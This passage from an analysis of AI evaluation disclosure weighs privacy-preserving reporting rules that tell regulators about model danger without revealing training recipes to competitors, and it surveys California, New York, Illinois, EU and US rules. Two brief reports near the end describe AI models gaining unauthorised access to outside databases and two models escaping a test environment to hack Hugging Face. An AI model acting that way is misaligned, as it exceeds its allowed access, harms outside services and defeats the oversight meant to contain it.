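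Many first stages meet this condition, and some are much more useful to the regulator than others. For example, the developer could choose which models get "leans A" without regard to danger. The crossing rates would then stay at 0.8 and 0.2 after the hint, and the regulator would be right 80% of the time instead of 86.7%. Xu and Zhao, like Strack and Yang, also count information about the secret, so both rules are undominated. To find the best rule for a particular decision, the developer would solve an optimal transport problem for each possible first stage, finding the best way to pair up two distributions, and then use linear programming to choose among the first stages. Xu and Zhao acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation.

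The first stage uses the whole privacy limit if every hint leaves the competitor with an extreme posterior, a permitted belief that isn't an average of other permitted beliefs. With two recipes and ε = ln 2, a competitor that started at 50% may end anywhere between 33.3% and 66.7%, and the extreme posteriors are those two endpoints. If a hint left the competitor at 50%, the developer could replace it with two hints, one leading to each endpoint.

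With more recipes, an extreme posterior under inferential privacy divides them into a favoured group E and the rest, and multiplies the odds of any favoured recipe against any other by e^ε. If p(s) is the prior probability of recipe s, the posterior is

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}\,p(s)}{e^{\varepsilon}\,p(E) + 1 - p(E)} \;\text{ for } s \text{ in } E, \qquad P(s) = \frac{p(s)}{e^{\varepsilon}\,p(E) + 1 - p(E)} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

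Suppose again that a training run was small, medium or large with equal probability. With ε = ln 2, one extreme posterior gives 50% to large and 25% to each of the others, while another gives 40% each to medium and large and 20% to small. Three possible sizes give six extreme posteriors, and n possible recipes give 2ⁿ − 2. Each extreme posterior corresponds to a pattern of wide and narrow cells in the grid.

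The best rule for a regulator doesn't always go to these extremes. With crossing rates of 0.3 and 0.1, "does not cross" changed the competitor's odds by a factor of 1.21, though the limit was 2. If that report had leaked more, the regulator would have learned more about the recipe but nothing more about the danger.

### Several training choices at once

Differential privacy protects each choice in a recipe separately, so a report can change the odds between two recipes that differ in K choices by a factor of up to e^(Kε). In *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier*, Xu and Zhao show that an extreme posterior sorts recipes with K choices into at most K + 1 levels. Each level up multiplies the odds by e^ε, and recipes that differ in one choice are at most one level apart.

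Take two independent choices, whether to use heavy reinforcement learning and whether to include a lot of laboratory data, and suppose that all four combinations are equally likely. With ε = ln 2, a report can leave the competitor with these probabilities:

| | Little laboratory data | A lot of laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| Light reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | 22.2% | 44.4% |

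The competitor is 66.7% confident about each choice, exactly as if the developer had protected that choice alone. But the odds of "both" against "neither" have risen from 1 to 4, whereas inferential privacy for the whole recipe would have stopped them at 2. (Xu and Zhao write at one point that two choices allow only two levels, but this example has three, which their own theorem permits.)

For choices that are less than perfectly correlated, Ghosh and Kleinberg give a bound on how much the correlation weakens each choice's protection. If the total influence of the other choices on any one choice is at most 1 − δ, on a scale they define, then a differential privacy limit of ε guarantees an inferential privacy limit of 2ε/δ for each choice. With δ = 0.5, a developer that wants to keep the odds on each choice from more than doubling would have to set ε at about 0.17 instead of 0.69. As the total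 influence approaches 1, the bound grows without limit.

A report that leaks nothing about each choice on its own can still leave information exposed. Kuwahara and Mikami (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare*, consider a platform that publishes a number statistically independent of what any single buyer would pay for a product. The number still reveals how the buyers' valuations are related, so a seller that learns the other buyers' valuations can infer something about the remaining one. The paper proves that this kind of privacy rule doesn't narrow how the gains can be divided between seller and buyers, and that the seller can even capture all the gains.

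An AI developer could make the same mistake by revealing whether its choices for reinforcement learning and laboratory data matched, meaning that both were "heavy" or neither was. A competitor would still put the chance of "heavy" at 50% for each choice but could rule out two of the four recipes. A promise that "no report reveals anything about any single training choice" would allow this report. Differential privacy would forbid it, because changing one choice would change the report, and so would inferential privacy for the whole recipe.

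### Reports with many scores

A developer could compute the best rule today for one yes-or-no verdict and about ten recipes or bands of recipes. None of these methods can handle a full system card, which contains many scores. Wang and colleagues' results cover only yes-or-no verdicts. Strack and Yang's results cover scores with many values, but only under perfect privacy. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future research.

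Xu and Zhao's construction covers reports with many scores in principle. But a recipe with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible versions, which have about 10³⁰⁸ extreme posteriors under inferential privacy. If the report covered 20 danger thresholds, there would be about a million possible combinations of results. The developer would have to estimate the probability of each combination under each recipe, about a billion probabilities in total, from a small number of large training runs. Sorting recipes into bands would help less than it does for one verdict, because two recipes can have the same crossing rate for biological weapons and very different ones for hacking. Xu and Zhao leave open which of the many undominated rules is best for a given decision.

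*Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (2026) uses a linear program to approximate the best rule for a simpler version of the problem, in which whoever writes the report can't see the secret. The method measures usefulness by mutual information, so the rule it finds may not be the best one for a particular regulator. It also allows a different privacy limit for each report, which could suit AI evaluations, because a regulator might accept a strict limit on routine reports but insist that the developer always disclose a dangerous result. In the example with crossing rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the developer could publish every result plainly if the report "crosses" were allowed to triple the odds and the limit stayed at 2 for every other report.

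In the meantime, a developer could reduce its results to one verdict, but the regulator would then lose most of the detail. The developer could instead apply the two-recipe formula to each threshold separately. Each report would meet the limit, but a competitor who read them all could learn more than the limit allows.

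## How the guarantee fails over time: later measurements, repeated reports and wrong priors

The best rules limit what a competitor learns from a single report, assuming that the competitor knows nothing else about the model and that the developer knows exactly how often each recipe produces a dangerous model. In practice, competitors can test the model after its release, read the next report, and sometimes estimate those rates better than the developer did, and any of these can break the limit.

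### When a competitor tests the model later

Suppose the developer in the two-recipe example uses the zero-leakage rule and reports "unresolved". The competitor still assigns each recipe a 50% probability. A month later, the competitor tests the released model and finds that it crosses the threshold. Under the rule, unresolved models that cross the threshold all come from recipe A and those that don't all come from recipe B, so the competitor now knows for certain that the developer used recipe A.

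This can happen with 60 of the 100 models. At ε = ln 2, the "higher concern" and "lower concern" reports have the same weakness and cover 40 of the 100. If the developer had published the plain result, the competitor would have stopped at 80%.

Wang and colleagues proved that under a best rule, the recipe and the report together always determine the result. This makes the rules informative, but it also means that with two recipes and an inconclusive report, a competitor that learns the result can work out the recipe. Percentile reports are even more fragile, because they have this problem for every model. "69th percentile for its recipe" meant a score of 65 under recipe A and 45 under recipe B, so a competitor that measures 65 can be sure the model used recipe A. The published score alone would have left it 95% sure.

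Cryptographers use the same effect on purpose. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) studies a sender whose message is statistically independent of the facts. An outsider learns nothing from the message, but a receiver with a second piece of information can combine the two to learn about the facts. In an "unresolved" report, the recipe is the hidden content and the test result is the key, which the developer makes available when it releases the model.

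Issa and colleagues argue that limiting a report's leakage is still a reasonable aim when the designer doesn't know what else an observer will find out. Their argument holds for a leaked memo about the recipe, which would do the same damage with or without the report, but not for a test result, because the developer used that result to choose the report. According to a theorem by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, which Ghosh and Kleinberg cite, no rule can guard a useful report against everything a competitor might learn.

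How much the developer loses depends on what the competitor has to decide. If the competitor must choose one recipe however unsure it is, it will be right 80% of the time with or without the "unresolved" reports. With them, it is certain in 60 cases and 50% confident in the other 40, which still averages to 80%. But a competitor that commits to a large training run only when it is more than 90% sure would never act on the plain result, whereas with the reports it would act in those 60 cases. The reports also help a competitor whose tests are imperfect. If its tests are right 90% of the time, it is 74% confident in a recipe from the tests alone and 90% confident after an "unresolved" report.

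To see how a developer can prevent this, split the competitor's final odds into parts:

$$\frac{P(A \mid t,y)}{P(B \mid t,y)} = \frac{P(y \mid A)}{P(y \mid B)} \times \frac{P(t \mid y,A)}{P(t \mid y,B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is what the result itself reveals, a factor of 4 in either direction, and no reporting rule can change it. The second is what the report adds once the competitor knows the result. If the noise ignores the recipe, this ratio is always 1, and the competitor ends at 80% as if the developer had published the plain result. A developer could also compromise by using the recipe but capping the second ratio at 2. These are the most accurate rules of each kind at ε = ln 2:

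| Rule | Regulator judges correctly | Competitor's confidence after testing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the recipe freely | 86.7% | 100% in 40% of cases, otherwise 66.7% |
| Uses the recipe, second ratio at most 2 | 82.9% | At most 88.9% |
| Ignores the recipe | 77.8% | 80% |

If competitors can soon test an ability reliably, though, none of these rules is worth using, and the developer should publish the plain result. The competitor will reach at least 80% within weeks anyway, so the regulator would be giving up accuracy for only a short delay. Rules that use the recipe make more sense for models that stay inside the company, or for dangerous abilities that outsiders can't measure because the released version refuses the requests. Even then, the result has to stay hidden for as long as the recipe is worth protecting, and somebody may find a way around the refusals.

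### Several reports on one model

A developer may report on one model several times, for example to regulators in two countries. Suppose it applies the zero-leakage rule twice, with a new random draw each time. A dangerous model from recipe A is reported as "crosses" with probability 1/4 and "unresolved" with probability 3/4, so the two reports differ 37.5% of the time. Anyone who sees both then knows that the model is dangerous and came from recipe A, because dangerous models from recipe B are never reported as "unresolved". Differing reports on a safe model likewise reveal that it came from recipe B. Overall, two reports reveal the recipe for certain in 30% of cases, and five do so in 61%.

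The developer can avoid this by drawing once for each model, keeping the draw and giving every reader the same answer.

Two documents can together reveal what neither reveals alone. Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin and publishes the outcome. In a second document, it publishes the same outcome if it used recipe A and the opposite one if it used recipe B. Each document shows heads half the time under either recipe, so on its own it reveals nothing about which was used. A reader with both can identify the recipe by checking whether the outcomes match.

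Bai, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* that limits on an observer's beliefs don't automatically hold when several outputs are combined. In one of their examples, a database holds at least three random bits. Half the time the mechanism reveals which of the other bits match the first one, and otherwise it reveals whether a certain group of bits has an odd or even sum. No single output changes the odds on any bit, but an observer needs only three outputs on average to reconstruct the whole database. When they limited the leakage under a whole range of plausible priors, an observer could still expect to learn the secret within three runs.

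They then work out what a rule needs to keep the total leakage from several reports within the sum of their separate limits. Comparing recipes A and B on average over the possible results isn't enough. For the limit to hold for summaries of the reports too, each combination of recipe and result needs a counterpart under the other recipe, such that no report is more than e^ε times as likely for one as for the other. The zero-leakage rule fails this test for every ε because a dangerous model from recipe A can get "crosses" or "unresolved", but recipe B's dangerous models never get "unresolved" and its safe models never get "crosses". Noise that ignores the recipe passes because it treats dangerous models from both recipes the same way.

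Bai and colleagues also found that the part of the leakage that comes from correlation counts only once, however many reports describe the same data. In the example, the result is correlated with the recipe by a factor of at most 4. If each of k reports has a second ratio of at most e^η, a competitor that reads them all can change its odds by at most

$$4 \times e^{k\eta}.$$

If the noise doesn't depend on the recipe, η is zero, and the developer could publish a hundred noisy reports on one model without taking the competitor past 80%, though the regulator would soon work out the result.

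### Reports on a series of models

Each new model made with the same recipe produces a new result, which gives competitors more evidence about the recipe. If two reports are independent given the recipe, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two reports at ε = ln 2 could change the odds by a factor of 4 and raise a competitor's confidence in one recipe from 50% to 80%. Ten reports could change the odds by a factor of 1,024. The change would usually be smaller, because some reports would point to recipe A and others to recipe B. With the best rule at ε = ln 2, a competitor would guess the recipe correctly 67% of the time after one report, 79% after five and 86% after ten.

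A developer can limit the total by setting one budget for the recipe and keeping the sum of ε across all its reports within that budget. If a budget of ln 2 is split equally between reports on two models, each report can change the odds by a factor of up to √2, and the regulator judges each model correctly 78.6% of the time.

Equal shares waste part of the budget, because the two reports point in opposite directions about half the time, which leaves the competitor back at 50%. Xu and Zhao's two-stage construction suggests a better plan, in which the developer uses the whole ln 2 on the first model and the zero-leakage rule for every later one. The regulator then judges the first model correctly 86.7% of the time and later ones 80% of the time. The zero-leakage rule alone would give only 70%, but the regulator can use the first report's hint about the recipe whenever a later model is "unresolved".

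This plan leaves nothing in reserve, so even if the fifth model raises the most concern, the developer can answer with certainty about that model only 40% of the time. The plan also relies on the zero-leakage rule, so it is safe only if competitors can't test the models.

A leakage budget needs a measure that adds up reliably over successive releases. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2024) provides one by adapting maximal leakage, which measures how much a report improves an observer's guesses, to a single specified secret and the worst possible prior. The developer doesn't have to know the crossing rates to use it. But the measure still averages over reports, and assuming the worst prior is very pessimistic. Even a plain verdict counts as revealing the recipe completely, because an observer might believe that recipe A always produces dangerous models and recipe B never does.

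Developers also change their recipes between models. Ghosh and Kleinberg describe a family in which each child's record matches the parent's with some probability, and ask how much an observer can learn about one member from everybody's data. A series of models is similar. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of using the same recipe as the one before, and each report may double the odds on its own model's recipe. If every report points to A, a competitor's confidence about the newest model levels off at 90%, because older reports become less relevant. With a 70% chance of keeping the recipe, it levels off at 75%. A competitor can learn more about a model in the middle of a long series, since reports on both earlier and later models provide evidence about it. With a 90% chance of keeping the recipe, confidence about such a model could reach 98%.

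Ghosh and Kleinberg proved that, when records tend to match like this, the worst case is always one in which all the evidence points the same way as strongly as the limit allows. Ordinary noise added to a total can produce this case, so a developer can't dismiss it as contrived. Their bound of 2ε/δ for weakly correlated data offers little help here because, in a long series, it gives no limit once each recipe matches the previous one more than about 68% of the time. They also show, by analogy with magnets, that a slight increase in correlation can sometimes weaken privacy suddenly.

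### When the assumed crossing rates are wrong

A developer has to know the crossing rates to write its rule. Suppose it assumes 0.8 and 0.2, but the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1 and the competitor knows it. Under the zero-leakage rule, a dangerous model from recipe A gets "crosses" a quarter of the time and a dangerous model from recipe B always does, so

$$\frac{P(\text{crosses} \mid A)}{P(\text{crosses} \mid B)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.1} = 2.25.$$

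The report "does not cross" should have revealed nothing, but it raises the competitor's confidence in recipe B from 50% to 69%. "Unresolved" still reveals nothing. Errors in the other direction also reveal information: if the true rates are 0.7 and 0.3, "crosses" makes the competitor 63% confident in recipe B.

This harm comes only from misjudging how the recipe affects the result. Misjudging the competitor's prior on the recipe doesn't cause it, because the limit doesn't depend on that prior.

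Noise that doesn't depend on the recipe also limits the harm from wrong rates better. The rule that reports the truth with probability 7/9 was meant to limit the competitor to 66.7%. If the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the competitor can reach 72%, but the maximum under any rates is 77.8%. The zero-leakage rule has no such ceiling, because if recipe B never produced a dangerous model, a report of "crosses" would prove that the recipe was A.

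A developer that is unsure of the rates can't promise zero leakage and still be useful. The probability of each report under recipe A would have to stay the same whatever A's true crossing rate, which is possible only if the report ignores the result. With some leakage allowed, it can design for a range. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions*, proved for a closely related limit that leakage is greatest at the edges of the range, so the developer only has to check the extreme cases. In the example, with each rate known to within 0.1, these are the four combinations of 0.7 or 0.9 for recipe A with 0.1 or 0.3 for recipe B. The accuracy a regulator can get at ε = ln 2, if the true rates are 0.8 and 0.2, then depends on what the developer knows:

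| What the developer knows about the rates | Regulator judges correctly |
|---|---|
| Their exact values | 86.7% |
| Their values to within 0.1 | 79.3% |
| Nothing | 66.7% |

With no knowledge, the best rule is to use randomised response, reporting the truth two times in three and the opposite otherwise, whatever the recipe. Grosse and colleagues reach the same rule for a yes-or-no secret when they allow for every possible distribution. *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2026) calls this kind of protection over-conservative, because the limit is set by a prior under which the observer was already certain.

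Knowing the rates to within 0.1 is a lot to ask. By the bound that Grosse and colleagues use, an estimate from m independent models is that close with probability 1 − δ if

$$m \ge \frac{2}{0.2^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For 95% confidence, that means 185 models from each recipe. This bound is cautious, but an ordinary statistical approximation still gives about 60. A developer may have trained only one or two large models with a given recipe, so the developer would have to rely on small training runs and hope that the rates carry over to large models.

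A simpler precaution is to leave a margin for error. Bai and colleagues consider probabilities that may each be up to 20% too high or too low, so the true ratio of two such probabilities can be 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times the estimated ratio. Suppose a developer wants to be sure the odds don't more than double, and trusts its estimate of how often each report appears under each recipe to within 20%. It should then design for a factor of 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33.

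### Which failures matter most when models change quickly

Later testing is the most urgent problem for models on sale when new models appear every few weeks, and repeated reports make it worse. Suppose a developer makes three models with one recipe and uses the zero-leakage rule to report on each, and a competitor then tests all three. The competitor learns the recipe for certain if at least one report was "unresolved", which happens 94% of the time, or 78% with the best rule at ln 2. If the developer had published three plain results instead, the competitor would guess the recipe correctly 90% of the time but could never be certain.

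For models that competitors can't test, accumulation is the bigger worry. A developer that gives every model its own budget of ln 2 may think it has kept its promise each time, while a competitor that reads all the reports steadily learns more about the recipe. The developer should therefore set one budget for the recipe and carry it over from one model to the next. Frequent releases can help, because a recipe that the developer abandons after six months needs protection for less time. But a small adjustment to the data mix shouldn't count as a new recipe with a new budget.

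Wrong rates do less damage in any one report, but the same mistake recurs in every report that relies on them. In the example with true rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a competitor that read ten supposedly zero-leakage reports on models from one recipe would identify the recipe about three times in four. A developer that releases a model every few weeks has little time to correct its estimates before it must publish again. It should therefore design for a range of rates from the start and accept that the regulator will get a somewhat less accurate report.

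## Confidential reports to regulators, public summaries and visible decisions

So far, the regulator and competitors have read the same report, so hiding the recipe also meant hiding some of the danger. A developer can instead send the regulator a confidential file with the full results and publish only a summary. If the developer reports honestly, the regulator then knows whether the model is dangerous. Competitors can still see what the regulator does after reading the file, and they may get hold of the file itself.

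### A file, a summary and a decision

With two channels, the regulator sees the file, which contains the result and perhaps the recipe. Everyone else sees the summary, T, and any visible decision by the regulator, D, such as restricting the model. A competitor will combine the two, so the privacy limit has to cover them together:

$$\frac{P(T=t,\, D=d \mid S=s_1)}{P(T=t,\, D=d \mid S=s_2)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

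Wang and colleagues study a single report, but their limit also applies here if one treats the summary and the decision as one report.

If competitors can't see any of the regulator's decisions, the developer can leave the summary blank. In the two-recipe example, the regulator is then always right and the competitor stays at 50%, but the public learns nothing. To inform the public without informing competitors, the developer still needs the reporting rules for a single report.

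Competitors can usually see some of the regulator's decisions. If the regulator restricts exactly the dangerous models, competitors can infer the result from those decisions, and their confidence in one recipe rises to 80%, the same as if the developer had published the plain result.

A carefully designed summary can make this worse. Suppose the developer publishes "unresolved" under the zero-leakage rule and the regulator, having read the file, restricts the model. The decision reveals the recipe, just as a competitor's own test of an "unresolved" model would. The developer and the regulator therefore have to plan the summary and the decision together. If the decision will be accurate and visible, the summary shouldn't add anything to it.

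### The limit on visible decisions

Now suppose the regulator's decision must itself stay within ε = ln 2. Let d_A be the share of recipe A's models that the regulator restricts, and d_B the share of recipe B's. Since 80% of recipe A's models are dangerous, the regulator must be wrong about at least 0.8 − d_A of them. Since 20% of recipe B's are dangerous, it must be wrong about at least d_B − 0.2 of those. The recipes are equally likely, so

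$$P(\text{right}) \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8 - d_A) + (d_B - 0.2)\big] = 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A - d_B).$$

The privacy limit applies both to restricting a model and to leaving it alone:

$$d_A \le 2\,d_B, \qquad 1 - d_B \le 2\,(1 - d_A).$$

Adding these two conditions gives 3(d_A − d_B) ≤ 1, so the two shares can differ by at most a third. The regulator can therefore be right at most 0.7 + 1/6 = 86.7% of the time, however much it knows. For any limit up to ln 4, the same steps give

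$$P(\text{right}) \le 0.7 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

A regulator that read only the best public report would also be right 86.7% of the time. The confidential file doesn't improve accuracy here because competitors can see the regulator's decision. The decision therefore counts as a public report, and it can't be more accurate than the best report the limit allows.

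To reach 86.7%, the regulator would restrict about 33 of the 50 models from recipe A, leaving 7 dangerous ones unrestricted. It would also restrict about 17 of the 50 from recipe B, including 7 safe ones. It would know which of these decisions were wrong because it had read the file. The cautious policy of restricting every dangerous model and 20 of the safe ones also stays within the limit, but it is right only 80% of the time.

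Either policy would be hard to defend in public. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants mandatory disclosures and judicial review whenever the US government tries to restrict a model. A court would ask the regulator for its reasons, and any reasons that competitors can read count towards the limit. For a serious danger, loosening the limit would probably be better than making decisions the regulator knows are wrong. At ε = ln 4, the regulator can act correctly every time, and the competitor ends at 80% confidence.

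### What a regulator can do in private

The file is most useful for decisions that competitors can't see. A regulator can ask for more tests, require better security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or limit how the developer's own staff use the model. It could require such measures for the 7 dangerous models on which it had taken no public action. Safeguards that customers would notice, such as new refusals, aren't private, because competitors can be customers.

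A regulator can also prepare for a dangerous model before its release. A US executive order of June 2026 includes a plan for developers to give selected "trusted partners" early access, partly to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure" (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). A power company could then use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers had it. But every partner with access can also test the model, so each additional partner increases the risk that a competitor learns the results.

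Delay helps if the recipe loses its value quickly. A regulator could keep its first decision within the limit and correct any mistakes six months later, when rivals have probably found the recipe anyway. The correction would reveal the recipe, since all the dangerous models the regulator first left alone came from recipe A, but by then this would matter less. Until then, people would be exposed to the danger, so delay suits minor restrictions better than urgent ones. The regulator should also take equally long to decide on every model. If it cleared safe models in a week and spent a month on dangerous ones, competitors could infer the result from the wait.

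### A comparison with bank stress tests

Bank regulators also have to decide how much confidential information to publish. In a stress test, a regulator estimates how a bank would cope with a severe recession, often using information that investors don't have. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), the economists Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner studied what the regulator should tell investors afterwards. Banks in their model need a minimum amount of cash, which they can raise by selling a risky asset for what investors expect the asset to be worth.

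Take a minimum of $1 billion and 100 banks, half of them with strong assets and half with weak ones. The following numbers are hypothetical, and neither the banks nor the investors can tell the assets apart without the regulator's help:

| | Strong asset | Weak asset | Banks that raise $1 billion if the regulator publishes nothing | If it publishes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | $1.4 billion | $0.8 billion | 100 | 50 |
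| Bad times | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion | 0 | 50 |

In good times, the average asset is worth $1.1 billion, so every bank can sell for enough if the regulator discloses nothing. In bad times, the average is only $0.8 billion, so no bank can. The regulator can then do better than full disclosure by giving a "pass" to all the strong banks and a third of the weak ones. The assets of the banks that pass are worth exactly $1 billion on average, so about 67 banks raise enough. Goldstein and Leitner show that the best rule can be more complicated when banks know the value of their own assets, because a strong bank may refuse to sell at the average price.

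An AI regulator could copy the bank regulator's announced rule and its deliberate mixing of different cases, but for a different reason. The bank regulator hides test results because investors' ignorance helps some weak banks survive. An AI regulator should hide only what a result reveals about the model's recipe. If it gave a "pass" to a third of dangerous models, it would be hiding what the public most needs to know.

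Visible decisions are a problem for the bank regulator too. If it passes a weak bank and then orders the bank to stop paying dividends, investors can work out that the bank was weak.

### If the file leaks

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole file, including the recipe, reaches a competitor. This arrangement, like the rule that publishes the recipe one time in twenty, violates the bound for every finite ε, even if the public summary is blank.

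The developer can still give a weaker guarantee that tolerates rare failures. Researchers in differential privacy do this with a second number, δ. If X is everything a competitor sees and E is any set of things it might see, the guarantee is

$$P(X \in E \mid s_1) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(X \in E \mid s_2) + \delta.$$

If the public summary and any visible decision together stay within ln 2, and the file has a 5% chance of leaking under either recipe, the arrangement satisfies this with ε = ln 2 and δ = 0.05. This means the competitor's odds at most double unless the file leaks.

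On its own, this guarantee would let a developer deliberately publish its recipe one time in twenty. The developer should therefore promise that everything it intends to publish stays within ε, and use δ only for accidental disclosures.

How much a 5% chance of a competitor seeing the file matters depends on what the file contains. In the earlier example, a competitor would gain $100 million by choosing the right one of two recipes and expected to gain $50 million by guessing. A file that named the right recipe would be worth another $50 million to it, so a 5% chance of seeing that file is worth $2.5 million. A summary at ln 2 can be worth much more, $17 million. But a file detailed enough for a competitor to copy a method might be worth $1 billion, and a 5% chance of seeing it would be worth $50 million.

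The risk also grows with each copy. If four agencies each hold the file and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18.5%. For twenty quarterly filings, each with a 5% chance of leaking, it is 64%. In practice, these risks aren't independent, since one intrusion could expose every filing in an archive.

Several kinds of leak are plausible:

- **Intrusion.** AI models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026.
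- **People changing jobs.** Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its contributors has joined the California office that receives developers' confidential filings, one has joined Anthropic and one has joined OpenAI. There is no suggestion that any of them misused a file, but confidentiality rules can't make people forget what they have read.
- **Litigation and records requests.** Someone suing a developer may ask a court for the file, and journalists or campaigners may request the government's copy under freedom of information law.

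The simplest precaution is to include the result in the file but leave out the recipe. A leak then raises a competitor's confidence only to 80%, which ε = ln 4 covers without any δ. This protection fails if the developer used the recipe to write the public summary, because a leaked result would then do as much damage as a competitor's own test.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

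Developers in 2026 have several confidential channels, which differ in who sees what:

| | What officials receive | What the public sees | Protection for the confidential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Safety framework and summarised test results, with redactions | Need-to-know access and an exemption from the state's records law |
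| New York | The same, on a schedule the state agrees to | The same | Access for authorised staff and a similar exemption |
| Illinois | The same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | The same, plus the redacted audit report | A similar exemption; the auditor sees unredacted documents under the developer's security rules |
| EU Code of Practice | A model report, normally unredacted | A summary, where needed to deal with serious risks | The AI Act's confidentiality duty |
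| US federal framework | Early access to the model | No published framework or results | Classification and claimed exemptions from the federal records law |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which is already in force, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results for a model on sale. A system card can serve this purpose. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 announcement of an earlier version, mentioned only intellectual property as a reason for redaction.

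The confidential channel covers only risks from models that a company uses internally, and the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services just a summary of those risks. For a model on sale, officials read the same redacted document as competitors. The law requires the developer to keep the full version, but its provisions on redaction and confidential filing don't entitle the office to see it, so an investigator would presumably need a subpoena or some other general power.

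The description of a redaction can also reveal which recipe a developer used. If reports on recipe A had a redacted section labelled "reinforcement learning for laboratory science" and reports on recipe B had no such section, competitors could identify the recipe from the label alone. A developer can avoid this by using the same headings and broad labels whatever its recipe.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A rule that sometimes has the developer publish the opposite of the true result may conflict with this. The developer could argue that it had announced the rule in advance, but writing "78% likely to cross the threshold" would be safer than writing "crosses". The best rules that use the recipe carry less of this risk, because under them a developer publishes "crosses" only for models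 that do cross.

The legal writer Andrea Martinez points out that the law's right to redact applies only to published documents, which leaves developers with trade-secret risks and possible breaches of confidentiality agreements with partners. OpenAI, by contrast, has asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reported that none of the law's disclosure rules applied when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Carnegie report also says that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that can check companies' claims.

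New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its redaction rules match California's, but it lets officials share the confidential summaries more easily. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may send them to other government bodies and "may consider" the risk to trade secrets when doing so. California's sharing clause covers incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, and it directs officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets. New York's exemption from records requests refers to assessments under section 1421, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption to them, though someone requesting the records could argue otherwise.

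Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site, without taking notes or copies. The state and the public receive a redacted version of the audit report, so an intruder in the state's computers would find little that wasn't already public.

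The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including its own safety framework. The act doesn't require a separate judgment of how dangerous each model is, but the same arrangement could provide one. An auditor who could see both the recipe and the result could apply a reporting rule that uses the recipe, which an ordinary outside tester can't do.

### The EU's model reports

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to the two-channel model. A developer that signs its safety chapter gives the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report explains how the developer assessed and reduced serious risks and why it considers the model safe enough to release. It also describes the model's architecture, training method and data at a high level. The developer may redact the report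 only where national security law requires it. The developer also publishes a summary if that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

The AI Office can therefore connect the result with the recipe, which no state official in the US can do from the required filings alone. A leak from the Office would also reveal much more, because a model report would contain at least an outline of the recipe. A developer in this system therefore can't honestly promise any finite ε without also allowing for δ. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but that duty can only make a leak less likely.

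The EU's separate duty to report serious incidents has gaps. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the duty's scope depends on one uncertain definition, and notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

### The secret US testing framework

The federal arrangement stems from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form, with classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and government review before release. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in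 the industry had wanted 14. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

Officials finished the detailed framework around 1 August. It tests models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

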